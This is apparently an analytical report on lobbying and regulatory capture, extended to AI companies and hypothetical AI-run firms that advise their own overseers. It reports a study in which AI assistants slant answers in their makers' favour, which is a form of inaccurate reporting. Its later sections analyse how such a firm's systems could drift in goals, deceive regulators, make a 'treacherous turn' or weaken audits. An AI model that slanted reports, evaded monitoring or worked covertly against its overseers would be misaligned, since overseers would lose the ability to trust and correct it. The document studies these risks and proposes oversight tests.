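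The evidence about what each side promised is somewhat mixed. Cespedes testified that another lobbyist, Robert Klaffky, slid a $400,000 cheque across a table to Householder in October 2018 and said that his clients cared very much about "our issue". Klaffky testified that they reached no agreement at that meeting. Without the texts, recordings and guilty pleas, jurors might have had to decide which lobbyist's account to believe.

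### Those who make rules and those who enforce them

In *Lobbying, Corruption and Other Banes*, Campos and Giovannoni start from the idea that a firm's choice between lobbying and bribery depends on whether it is trying to influence the people who make rules or the people who enforce them. An inspector can quietly excuse one factory from a rule, but changing the rule usually takes many legislators and a public vote, which makes bribery more expensive and harder to hide.

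The two economists tested predictions based on this idea with survey data from about 6,000 firms in 26 countries. They found that political institutions are an important factor in whether firms bribe or lobby. They also found that lobbying was the more effective way to gain political influence, and that it explained firms' growth better than corruption did, even in poorer countries. These results are uncertain because firms have good reason not to admit to bribery in a survey, and because growing firms can more easily afford to lobby. Still, they are evidence against the view that lobbying is just a polite form of bribery.

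FirstEnergy bribed a rule-maker, the Speaker of the Ohio House, whose power over the chamber helps explain the bribe. It may also have bribed an enforcer. Law360's *Ex-FirstEnergy Execs Face New Bribery Charges After Mistrial* reports that an Ohio grand jury has charged two of the company's former executives with bribing a utility regulator to secure the same bailout. Their first trial, on earlier charges, ended in a hung jury.

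## AI companies and AI-drafted bills in Washington, 2023 to 2026

People run OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, but these companies are a useful comparison for AI-run organizations because they know more about their technology than almost any official does, face new regulation, and are increasingly active in politics. AI models also now do some of lobbyists' work, such as summarizing and drafting bills.

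### A few million for lobbying, far more for elections

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the AI chip designer Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. That was 22 percent more than in the second quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier.

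The growth in lobbying spending is more certain than its exact level. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* gives second-quarter totals of $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI, about $4.4 million combined. POGO's percentages imply about $6.1 million for the same quarter. POGO may have added outside firms' fees to company totals that already included them.

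Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown fastest. It spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year in Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. In the first quarter of 2026 alone it spent $1.6 million, up from $360,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The company was then fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its technology. Older technology firms still spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

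Election spending is much larger than lobbying spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI companies, their leaders and their investors had given to super PACs and "dark money" groups by late September. Dark money groups spend on elections without naming their donors. POGO's lobbying total for the three companies since the start of 2024 is about $37 million, a fifth as much, although the two counts cover different sets of donors.

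The donors don't all want the same thing. The best-known super PAC, Leading the Future, gets money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future and a newer group, Innovation Council Action, want one national framework that would override state AI laws, and they try to defeat lawmakers who push for tougher rules (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). They argue that 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China.

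In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a rival group, Public First Action, which wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger ones. Stan notes that Anthropic restricted the gift to policy education.

### Reading the same record three ways

Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter campaign finance rules, takes the exchange view, arguing that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". It says AI companies gave millions for President Trump's 2025 inauguration, got influence over policy in return, and then turned to Congress.

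In July 2024, before most of these gifts, the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, so the timing doesn't show what the money achieved. In Congress, the industry's main request has so far failed. Trump's allies tried in 2025 to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but Congress dropped the provision at the last minute, according to Bloomberg Government. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In April 2026, Axios still described knocking down those laws as a distant goal.

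That failure is weak evidence against the exchange theory, since most of the election money came later. The money's effects should show in the Congress elected in November 2026, but it will be hard to tell whether it changed who holds seats or how sitting members act. A super PAC can help a sympathetic candidate win, which changes who holds the seat without changing anyone's position, much as FirstEnergy did for Larry Householder. It can also frighten a sitting member into dropping a bill, which is a kind of exchange because the member gives up a policy to avoid an attack. To find the second effect, a researcher would need to know which members had planned to support tougher rules and quietly stopped.

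The informational reading fits the lobbying better than it fits the election spending. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, and few members can judge how those bills would work in practice. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards in the second quarter, according to Axios, and met with members of both chambers, the White House and the Commerce Department. Michael Beckel of Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, told Fortune (2026) that companies want "friends in Washington who will listen to their perspectives", but companies want that kind of access under every theory.

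Officials also hear from organized opponents, which should make it harder for any one company to mislead them. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants AI companies to respect its members' copyrights, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Given this lobbying and Anthropic's gift, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that supports AI regulation, overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

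George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries seek regulation to keep out competitors. His argument suggests a self-interested motive for a company that asks for rules on itself, even though the request may seem especially believable because the rules would burden it too. A large AI company can afford safety testing that a start-up can't. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for this purpose. The Washington Examiner reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a post about the company's cooperation with the administration. Neither the accusation nor the reply shows whether the rules would be good for the public, which depends on what they require and whom they burden.

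The subsidy theory is the hardest to test here, because the filings don't name the members of Congress lobbyists helped. It predicts that Anthropic's experts spend most of their time with members who already want safety rules, and OpenAI's and Nvidia's with members who want a single, light national standard. If so, each group of members becomes better informed about its own side's case.

### A dispute over how to measure a limit

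In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both said that AI development may need limits, but they disagreed in public about what to measure. This technical question has large consequences for regulation.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, opened the dispute on November 22. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers track a quantity called perplexity. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text from what comes before, a stage known as pretraining. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the *n* pieces that really came next, then:

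loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right next word a probability of one in five would have a loss of 1.61 and a perplexity of 5. It would be about as uncertain as someone choosing among five equally likely words. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions, and a model that predicts text well has usually had to learn a good deal about what the text describes.

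Pachocki published OpenAI's own measurements, though he wrote that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. He suggested that developers promise not to cross common limits on perplexity and other measures until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. On November 30 Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the broader case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

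Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, welcomed the idea of shared measures, and described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The first drawback is that loss ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as coding. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

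The second is that a developer could make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) had made the same objection two days earlier in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, pointing out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Suppose one word in 200 contains a Z, and such a model gives each of those words a probability of one in a billion but is otherwise like the model with a perplexity of 5. Its perplexity would be 5.5, although it may write code just as well.

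The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence suggests that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan proposed also tracking how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

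Independent evidence supports the first objection but shows that a limit could still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall (margin of error 35 to 75 percent). If that held for the leading companies, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not hold, especially once a cap leaves companies with no other way to improve. OpenAI's own graph also supports the objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it shows little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, though the models improved greatly.

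### Rivals informing the public, or firms choosing their own test

There is a good case that the rivals were informing the public. OpenAI disclosed information that its competitors could use, which makes it more believable than a press release. Anthropic followed within two weeks, after critics urged it to, and used OpenAI's data to argue against OpenAI's proposal. Larsen and colleagues list four weaknesses that Pachocki had named himself, including the difficulty of comparing companies' figures and the neglect of progress outside pretraining. Anthropic also went against its own interest when it described its flawed training environments. A legislator who read both posts would know more about the problem than if only one company had written.

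But whoever picks the measure can influence the verdict, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a lobby that designs the study a regulator relies on. Mowshowitz points out that scores are hard to compare because they depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into pieces, and that OpenAI admits it tested on only a small amount of text. Because each company calculated its own figures, an overseer who adopted either company's measure today would have to trust its calculations as well as its choice of what to measure.

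The rivalry also protects the public only where the rivals disagree. OpenAI and Anthropic have good reason to expose flaws in each other's standards, but less reason to ask whether companies should set the limits at all. Pachocki's plan relies on developers' commitments, and Altman linked it to the White House Accords, under which the companies had agreed to establish safety standards. Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on superintelligence while funding a super PAC that opposes tougher state laws. These positions are consistent if he thinks the companies or the federal government should set the rules, but they let someone with a stake in the choice decide who sets them.

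Outsiders therefore matter more than the companies' argument with each other. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other ways to slow development. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, called perplexity a natural measure to track in many such schemes and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues for giving at least as much attention to how much of AI development is done by AI and whether monitoring is improving.

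None of this would appear in a lobbying report. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, an article published for the general public isn't a lobbying contact, even if its most likely readers are the officials deciding how to regulate its author.

### From a clumsy lobbyist to routine drafting

In early 2023 the legal scholar John Nay tested whether a language model could do a lobbyist's routine work (Nay 2023, *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*). He gave an OpenAI model the title, summary and subjects of a bill in Congress, along with a company's description of its own business. The model had to produce a yes-or-no answer on whether the bill might affect the company, with an explanation and a confidence level. If the answer was yes, it then wrote a letter to the bill's sponsor on the company's behalf.

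The model correctly classified 75.1 percent of 485 pairs of bills and companies. Most of the bills were irrelevant to the companies they were paired with, so always answering "no" would have been correct for 70.9 percent, or about 20 fewer pairs. An earlier model from the same series scored only 52.2 percent, and Nay expected rapid improvement.

Nay also asked the model for a letter on behalf of Alkermes, a drug company, about a bill that would make Medicare negotiate drug prices. The first letter warmly supported the negotiations, which would probably have cut the company's income. Nay then told the model to seek changes that would raise the company's profits but present them as serving broader purposes. The second letter praised the bill's goals and asked that negotiators take research, manufacturing and marketing costs into account, which a sponsor would have read as a reasonable request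 about fairness.

Nay thought cheap drafting could help nonprofits and ordinary citizens, who can't afford many lobbyists. He worried more that many automated letters, each fairly sensible, could gradually move policy away from what people wanted. The experiment couldn't test either prediction, since Nay didn't measure how officials responded to the letters.

By 2026 congressional staff and outside groups were using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT to draft legislation. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Politico investigation of the effect on the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text. Four staff members involved in drafting told Politico that AI use was becoming routine.

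The office was already busy. Its head, Warren Burke, testified in March 2026 that it had prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, though members introduced only 10,564 bills. Even with the 78 attorneys the office had in 2025, that workload would have meant more than one document per attorney every working day. The number of attorneys had grown by 59 percent since the Congress of 2019 and 2020, but their average experience had fallen by 22 percent, and 58 percent of them had served for less than ten years.

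AI drafts seem to have made this worse. A person who had advised the office told Politico that its lawyers spend "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than they would need to write it themselves. The mistakes are small but can change what a law does. This evidence is weaker than Burke's figures because it comes from interviews, many of them anonymous, and nobody has published a count of AI-drafted bills or the hours spent on them. Burke's figures mostly predate the routine use of AI, so they can't show that AI caused the workload.

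Still, the account describes a problem that the subsidy theory leaves out. Free help to one office can use up the time of counsel, whose expertise the whole House shares. Suppose counsel needs 10 hours to write a bill from scratch and 12 to repair an AI draft. If AI makes drafting so easy that a member's office sends five bills a month instead of requesting two, the office saves its own staff several days, but counsel's work rises from 20 hours to 60 and every other member has to wait longer.

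The shortage would also change which lobbyists are worth listening to. If anyone can produce a plausible draft, drafts that work, with their definitions and cross-references already checked, would still be scarce. A company with good lawyers and better models can offer them, but a small nonprofit using a chatbot may not be able to. AI could then help more groups write bills without helping them get those bills passed, which would only partly fulfill Nay's hope that it would spread influence more evenly.

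### Assistants that go easier on their makers

A staff member who uses an AI assistant to understand an AI bill is getting help from a product made by a company the bill would regulate. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether assistants play down their makers' controversies.

They collected 206 negative news stories about seven companies and gave them to 21 models, three from each company, with 25 kinds of request. These included summarizing the story, judging whether it was fair, saying whether it was a reason to regulate the company more, and suggesting how regulators should respond. Other AI models scored each answer from 1 to 5 on its tone, substance and completeness, without being told who had made the model they were grading.

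Finke and Casper estimated how much each company's models favoured their maker, after controlling for differences between models, stories, requests and graders. Without these controls, models might seem to favour their maker simply because the stories about it were mild or because the models were always polite. A score of 0 means no favouritism, and 1 means that the models are entirely favourable about their own company and entirely unfavourable about all the others.

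| Company | Estimated favouritism | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, while the last three are compatible with no favouritism. On the graders' five-point scale, the effect was about 0.6 points for xAI and between 0.1 and 0.2 for Anthropic and OpenAI. When asked whether an allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested OpenAI's data justified more regulation, one DeepSeek model answered no and brought up lawsuits against OpenAI.

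Finke and Casper registered their main tests in advance, and the graders showed no favouritism towards their own makers. Allowing for stories that broke after a model's training data ended hardly changed the results. But the study included few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba, and some models may have behaved differently because the prompts looked like a test. The newest models from all four companies showed the least favouritism, perhaps because the problem is shrinking or because newer models are better at detecting tests. Two Claude models sometimes disclosed, without being asked, that Anthropic had made them and told the user to allow for it, which no other model did.

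Finke and Casper can't say where the favouritism comes from. A company might have trained for it deliberately, or it might have arisen by accident, for example from training on employees' writing about the company. A model might also have learned to protect its maker's reputation without anyone intending it. The user gets the same slanted answer in each case, but only deliberate training would fit the usual picture of a company seeking influence.

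The main difficulty for a legislator's staff is that they don't expect the slant. They know what an OpenAI lobbyist wants and can discount it, but they may treat a ChatGPT summary as neutral, like the committee in the earlier example that trusted a think tank the manufacturer secretly controlled. Nor can they detect the slant from a single answer, since Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to measure an effect this small. It could still matter if hundreds of offices ask the same few models about the same bill, because the models' errors would all lean the same way, whereas those of hundreds of separate advisers would partly cancel out.

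AI companies have made such use very cheap. Anthropic, for example, has offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1, the Washington Examiner reports. The offer resembles the help lobbyists give legislators in the subsidy theory, except that it goes to opponents as well as allies. It is also an ordinary way to win customers. Even a slightly slanted assistant may leave an overworked office better informed than before.

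Finke and Casper tested how models discuss news stories, so their study doesn't show that any model has slanted a bill. Models may show more favouritism, or none, when they draft a definition or summarize testimony. Finke and Casper advise researchers and journalists to use models from more than one company, and that advice would also suit congressional staff. It would work best for questions about a single company. If every AI company opposed a bill, their models might share the same slant, and Finke and Casper's method wouldn't detect it because it compares each company's models with the others.

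## Judging an AI-run organization that gives expert help to its overseers

Suppose AI systems run the manufacturer from the earlier examples. A legislative committee writes the safety rules for its products, and an agency enforces them. The firm sends both bodies draft rules and technical studies, and its systems answer their staff's questions within minutes at any hour. The firm charges nothing for this and makes no campaign contributions. Its owners want safe products at a reasonable profit. The overseers need to know whether the systems running the firm still pursue that goal or have come to treat avoiding safety tests as a goal in itself.

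Scholars developed the three theories to explain human lobbyists, but each gives the overseers something to look for.

| Theory | The help is harmless if | The help is worrying if | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Officials can check the studies, or hear from someone who can | The firm decides which questions to study | Whether errors mostly favour the firm, and which results it left out |
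| Subsidy | Officials on all sides can get similar help | Help goes mainly to officials who favour lighter supervision | Which offices get help, and on which subjects |
| Exchange | Officials would decide the same way without it | Officials fear losing the help, or expect something else in return | Whether the help shrinks after a strict decision |

The reassuring answers depend on assumptions about human lobbyists that may not hold for this firm.

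### What the systems running the firm pursue

The subsidy theory assumes that officials know what a group wants, mostly from its public record. In an AI-run firm, a software update could change the systems' goals overnight without changing that record.

The manufacturer's owners may not know its aims either. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that an AI agent's goals emerge from its training, instructions and accumulated memories, and that nobody fully controls or observes the mix. They use words like "want" only to predict what a system will do, without claiming that it feels anything. A human lobbyist who hides a client's aims knows he is hiding them, but the manufacturer's owners could sign an inaccurate statement of its aims in good faith.

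AI systems also give overseers an advantage, because overseers can ask a copy of the same system the same question many times and change only who benefits. Suppose the agency describes 100 faulty products and asks whether each needs a further test, presenting half of them as the manufacturer's and half as a competitor's. If the system recommends the test for 48 of the competitor's products and only 30 of the manufacturer's, it is biased. No agency could run that experiment on a human lobbyist. But the experiment works only if the firm hands over the system it really uses and the system behaves as it does when nobody is testing it.

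Even a clear bias wouldn't prove drift, because a manufacturer whose systems haven't drifted would also prefer cheap tests, which raise its owners' profits. Drift shows when the firm lobbies for something its owners wouldn't want, such as a rule that costs them money but lets the systems act without human approval. The overseers therefore need to compare the firm's lobbying with its owners' wishes as well as with the public interest.

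### Why a good reputation may not keep the firm honest

In the earlier example of penalties for lying, officials caught one lie in five and the lobby lost 250 for each lie caught, so the average penalty per lie was 50, more than the 40 a lie could gain.

AI could change that result by producing more documents. Suppose the committee's staff can check 20 documents a month. If the firm sends 100, they check one in five. If it sends 1,000, they check one in 50, and the average penalty for a lie falls from 50 to 5. The penalty for a detected lie would then have to exceed 2,000 to deter lying. The staff could do better by checking the documents that matter most, if they can tell which those are.

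It may also be unclear whose reputation is at stake. Arbel and colleagues note that AIs "can copy, split, merge, swarm, and vanish at will". If officials caught the manufacturer lying, it could blame one system, delete it and quickly send another.

As a remedy, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, owned by identifiable people and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its AI manager would hold a digital certificate and could give other systems limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. The law would recognize an action as the A-corp's only if it carried the certificate, which anyone could check against a public registry. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to guard their A-corp's assets against systems with different goals. They also expect careless A-corps to go out of business, leaving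 lasting entities with stable goals and assets they could lose.

This would make the manufacturer's reputation more meaningful. But the proposal relies mainly on legal penalties, and a slanted study is usually legal. A committee could go further and accept only documents that carried the certificate, so that the firm couldn't disown them later.

A firm's reputation protects officials only while the firm needs it. Suppose being trusted is worth 10 a year to the manufacturer for the next 20 years, or 200 in all. The manufacturer won't risk that for a lie worth 40, but it will for a lie worth 300, such as one that persuades the committee to abolish independent audits. Years of accurate help would make that lie more believable, and without audits officials would be less likely to discover it.

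Arbel and colleagues discuss a similar worry, which AI safety researchers call a "treacherous turn," where an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise. They reply that A-corps would have a lawful way to pursue their goals, and so less reason to break the law. Courts could also seize a rogue A-corp's assets, and other A-corps that profit from a stable legal order would have reason to help stop it. These are good answers to open lawbreaking, but they are weaker against a technical amendment that relaxes audits for every AI-run firm, because the amendment would break no law and the other firms might welcome it.

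### Officials who would rather not admit they are lost

In *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, Hakenes and Schnabel (2013) show how an industry can win over a regulator without money or false statements. They wanted to explain why regulators before the 2008 financial crisis let banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. Under this approach, some banks cut their capital to as little as 2 percent of their assets.

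In their model, a bank searches for an argument against stricter regulation and shows the regulator only a favourable one. Most of the arguments a good bank examines are favourable, while a bad bank has to search longer to find one. In their example, half of all banks are good. If the regulator accepted any favourable argument, nearly every good bank would present one, but so would 94 percent of bad banks. Hearing an argument would then raise the chance that a bank is good from 50 to only 52 percent.

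The regulator needs that chance to be at least 60 percent, so he accepts only the more complex arguments, which take longer to find. About two-thirds of bad banks still find one. A less able regulator can't follow many of these arguments, but his future salary depends on seeming competent, so he approves the bank rather than admit it. More sophisticated banks make more complex arguments, so he understands fewer of them.

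An AI-run firm could make both problems worse, because its arguments might be harder to follow and it could search for them more cheaply. If searching cost a tenth as much, the same formula implies that practically every bad bank would find an acceptable argument. A regulator who kept the same standard would then learn almost nothing from hearing one, even if he fully understood it.

Something like this deference has happened in practice. According to ProMarket, a 2009 review of the New York Federal Reserve's bank supervision reported a widespread belief that supervisors showed banks "excessive deference" and were slow to find problems or follow them up. None of the supervisors seemed to be acting for material gain, so an investigator looking for payments would have found nothing wrong.

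Complexity doesn't always have this effect, however. In *Bank Stress Testing*, Schneider, Strahan and Yang (2023) studied the Federal Reserve's tests of whether banks could survive a severe crisis. Their results suggested that the tests had served the public interest, even though capture seemed likely because the tests are complex and opaque and the banks have a great deal at stake. One possible reason is that the Federal Reserve runs the tests with its own models instead of relying on the banks' models.

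Hakenes and Schnabel suggest three remedies: simpler rules, regulators whose skills and pay are closer to the industry's, and protection for regulators' careers. A simple rule for the manufacturer might require every product to survive 1,000 hours of use. It would suit some products badly, but agency staff could enforce it without understanding the firm's arguments.

The agency could also use AI to check the firm's work, and a consumer group could use it to write a reply. This works as long as someone independent has systems about as good as the firm's. Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization, says in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that if one AI provider is far ahead, only its own systems may be powerful enough to vet its systems, and they are hardly impartial. Several companies currently sell models of similar ability, so the agency could have one company's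 model check another's. It would need to make sure the firm didn't run on the model doing the checking.

### Help that an overseer can't afford to lose

Hall and Deardorff argue that a lobbyist can subsidize a legislator by adding to her office's resources, but can't take away what the office already has, such as its staff. This is true when the help is occasional and the office could manage without it, but constant help can replace the staff.

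Suppose the agency has 100 staff-hours a week for the manufacturer's products, and the firm's systems do work that would take another 60. Over five years, the agency doesn't replace engineers who leave, and its staff-hours fall to 50. With the firm's help, it still gets 110 hours of work done a week, more than the 100 its own staff did at the start. Without that help, it would get only 50 done. The firm never has to threaten to withdraw its help, because an engineer deciding whether to fail its product knows what the agency would lose.

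The agency's checks may also become less useful even if the firm is honest. Suppose the firm's systems miss 10 percent of dangerous faults, and the agency's engineers, working independently, miss 10 percent of the faults that reach them. Then one dangerous fault in 100 gets past both. If the agency instead has the firm's systems do the second check, they still miss 10 percent of dangerous faults, but these may be the same faults they missed the first time. In that case the second check catches nothing, and ten in 100 get through.

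Helping the committee could weaken the agency too. Hall and Miler explain that legislators who take the trouble to challenge an agency signal that ignoring them could lead to damaging investigations. But legislators have little capacity or incentive to do this, so free help can determine which challenges they make. The manufacturer could give the committee sharp questions about every delay its products face at the agency and none about faults the agency missed. Congress would then press the agency to be lenient, although the committee's members might sincerely believe they were holding it to account.

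The overseers could accept the help and still limit their dependence on it. The agency could keep enough engineers to do the essential work alone and carry out some reviews each year without the firm's systems. If those reviews found faults that the assisted ones had missed, it would know that the help was weakening its oversight in some way.

### What the firm could trade without money

A firm and a politician can trade favours even if the firm makes no campaign contributions. In Dahm, Dur and Glazer's account, the exchange starts with politicians or voters, who want a favour from the firm and support a policy it likes in order to get it. They note that this fits with campaign contributions being small. The manufacturer could open a factory in the committee chair's district, or lend its engineering systems to a project she cares about. It could also give her office an assistant that handles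 constituents' problems, which would help her more at election time than a $5,000 cheque.

No court would enforce such a deal, so each side has to expect to gain more by keeping it than by cheating. An AI-run firm has an advantage here because it need never retire and can keep a record of every favour, but the other side's patience matters just as much. Suppose the deal is worth 20 a year each to the firm and an official, and either could gain 50 by cheating once, which would end it. A firm that expects to deal with her for 20 years would lose 400 by cheating. If she plans to retire in two years, she would lose only 40, so she will cheat. The firm can foresee this and won't make the deal, however patient it is.

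Shelef (2024), in *Relational Influence Buying*, reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model and finds supporting evidence in the ages of members of Congress and in state term limits. The model also implies that some favours can't be traded even though both sides would gain. *Essays on Relational Contracts* models several donors dealing with one politician and finds that unenforceable deals may not reproduce some results of the standard contribution model, however patient the parties are.

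The firm could get around an official's short career by dealing with people who stay longer, such as the agency's permanent staff or a party organization. But the firm may be less patient than it looks, because, as Arbel and colleagues note, human owners who notice an A-corp's AI pursuing its own goals might take out the money and close it down.

A corrupt deal might be harder to investigate if few people worked at the firm. In the FirstEnergy case, prosecutors relied partly on people who cooperated, such as Tyler Fehrman, who refused a payment and recorded later conversations for the FBI. Hadshar points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that AI systems may have no good way to report wrongdoing. But they can leave detailed records of their messages and calculations, which human conspirators try not to do. A law requiring AI-run firms to keep those records would give investigators a partial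 substitute for human informants.

### Committees that still vote but decide less

Some writers worry more about many useful firms than about one dishonest firm. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI systems supply most of the work and the tax revenue, governments will have less reason to care what citizens want. This can happen without the systems plotting, because companies already gain by opposing some regulation and governments gain by automating their work.

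Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections and legislatures could survive in form. Politicians would still make decisions, but would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. People might need more AI to review those systems' work. The manufacturer's committee could reach this point without noticing. Its members would still debate and vote on every rule, but the systems they supervise would supply the draft, the study and the answers to questions about both.

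In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar imagines how this might happen to a government. A company called Apex supplies the computer systems for the council that oversees American AI development. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal fails. A few years later, systems belonging to the two companies draft most of the council's proposals, assess the options and control what other members see. The companies gain this influence without seizing the council, which still meets. The scenario shows how these steps could fit together, but it isn't evidence that they will.

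Hadshar also compares AI with oil. Some states that live off oil revenue neglect their citizens because they don't need their taxes, but Norway has remained democratic. One explanation is that Norway had strong institutions before it found oil. Another is that it depends on oil less. Oil provides about 30 percent of its state revenue by her estimate, compared with 70 percent in the Gulf states. The first explanation suggests that the manufacturer's overseers could build up their own expertise before accepting much help, and the second that they could limit how much of their work depends on one firm. Hadshar fears that dependence on AI will eventually be far greater than Norway's dependence on oil.

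John Nay, who tested a language model as a lobbyist, raises a problem that would arise even if AI systems obeyed every law. Nay considers law the only democratically legitimate record of a society's values from which AI systems can learn what not to do. If AI systems heavily influence the law, they will learn partly from rules they helped shape. The manufacturer could help weaken a safety rule and then comply with it, so an auditor who checked only for violations would find none.

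Arbel and colleagues answer the charge that A-corps would speed up people's loss of power. They argue that the profits of automation will go somewhere in any case, and that governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. People would keep the power to vote and regulate. They could ban AI from critical sectors, let A-corps grow only if they had proved trustworthy, or require developers to train AI systems in different ways so that the systems don't all have the same goals.

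Kulveit and colleagues, like Hadshar, already accept that people may keep the vote, but they doubt that voting will still determine what happens. The proposal to let only trustworthy A-corps grow shows why this disagreement is hard to settle in general. The rule gives the public real control if independent engineers judge the manufacturer's record, but if the agency relies on the manufacturer's own systems to judge it, the rule gives the firm a larger market and certifies its good behaviour.

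The committee could test which situation it is in by having outside experts slip serious mistakes into 20 of the drafts its members receive, then correct them before any vote. If the members and their staff caught 18, they would still be exercising judgement, but if they caught only two, they would be approving whatever arrived. Counting how often the committee rejects the firm's advice wouldn't be enough, because it should rarely reject good advice.

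### The cost of turning the firm away

The overseers could avoid all these dangers by refusing the firm's help, but the firm may know things that nobody else does. Its systems have observed how its products are made and how they fail. Without the firm's help, the overseers would have to guess, or spend public money rediscovering what the firm already knew.

In the earlier example of 100 products, the regulator was right 70 times with no study, and no more often when the firm designed the study to suit itself. If she had chosen the test and the firm had carried it out honestly, she could have been right all 100 times. Expert help from an interested party can therefore be very valuable if the overseer decides what to ask and can verify the answer.

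Hall and Deardorff make a broader case for accepting help. Legislators never have time to represent all their constituents on every issue, so a lobbyist who supplies research and labour lets them represent more people better. Committees with the fewest staff would benefit most. Since the gains go mainly to interests that can afford to help, the committee could accept the firm's research and pay for research on behalf of other groups.

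A ban would also silence mostly sound firms, 19 of every 20 if 5 percent of AI-run firms have drifted. The drifted firms could still pay charities to repeat their arguments, as some companies appear to do now, and officials would no longer know where the arguments came from. The overseers would do better to accept help openly, publish it and look for signs that distinguish drifted firms from sound ones.

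### Which signs distinguish drift from ordinary lobbying

An example with invented figures shows how much different signs can help overseers identify drifted firms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI-run firms (5 percent) have drifted. Drifted firms have reason to engage heavily with their overseers, and 80 percent do. But sound firms also want workable rules, and 60 percent engage just as heavily. Overseers also find that 40 percent of the drifted firms and 4 percent of the sound ones are working covertly to weaken their own audits.

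| Sign | Drifted firms with the sign (of 50) | Sound firms with the sign (of 950) | Chance that a firm with the sign has drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy expert engagement | 40 | 570 | 40 / 610 = 6.6% |
| Covert work to weaken its own audits | 20 | 38 | 20 / 58 = 34% |

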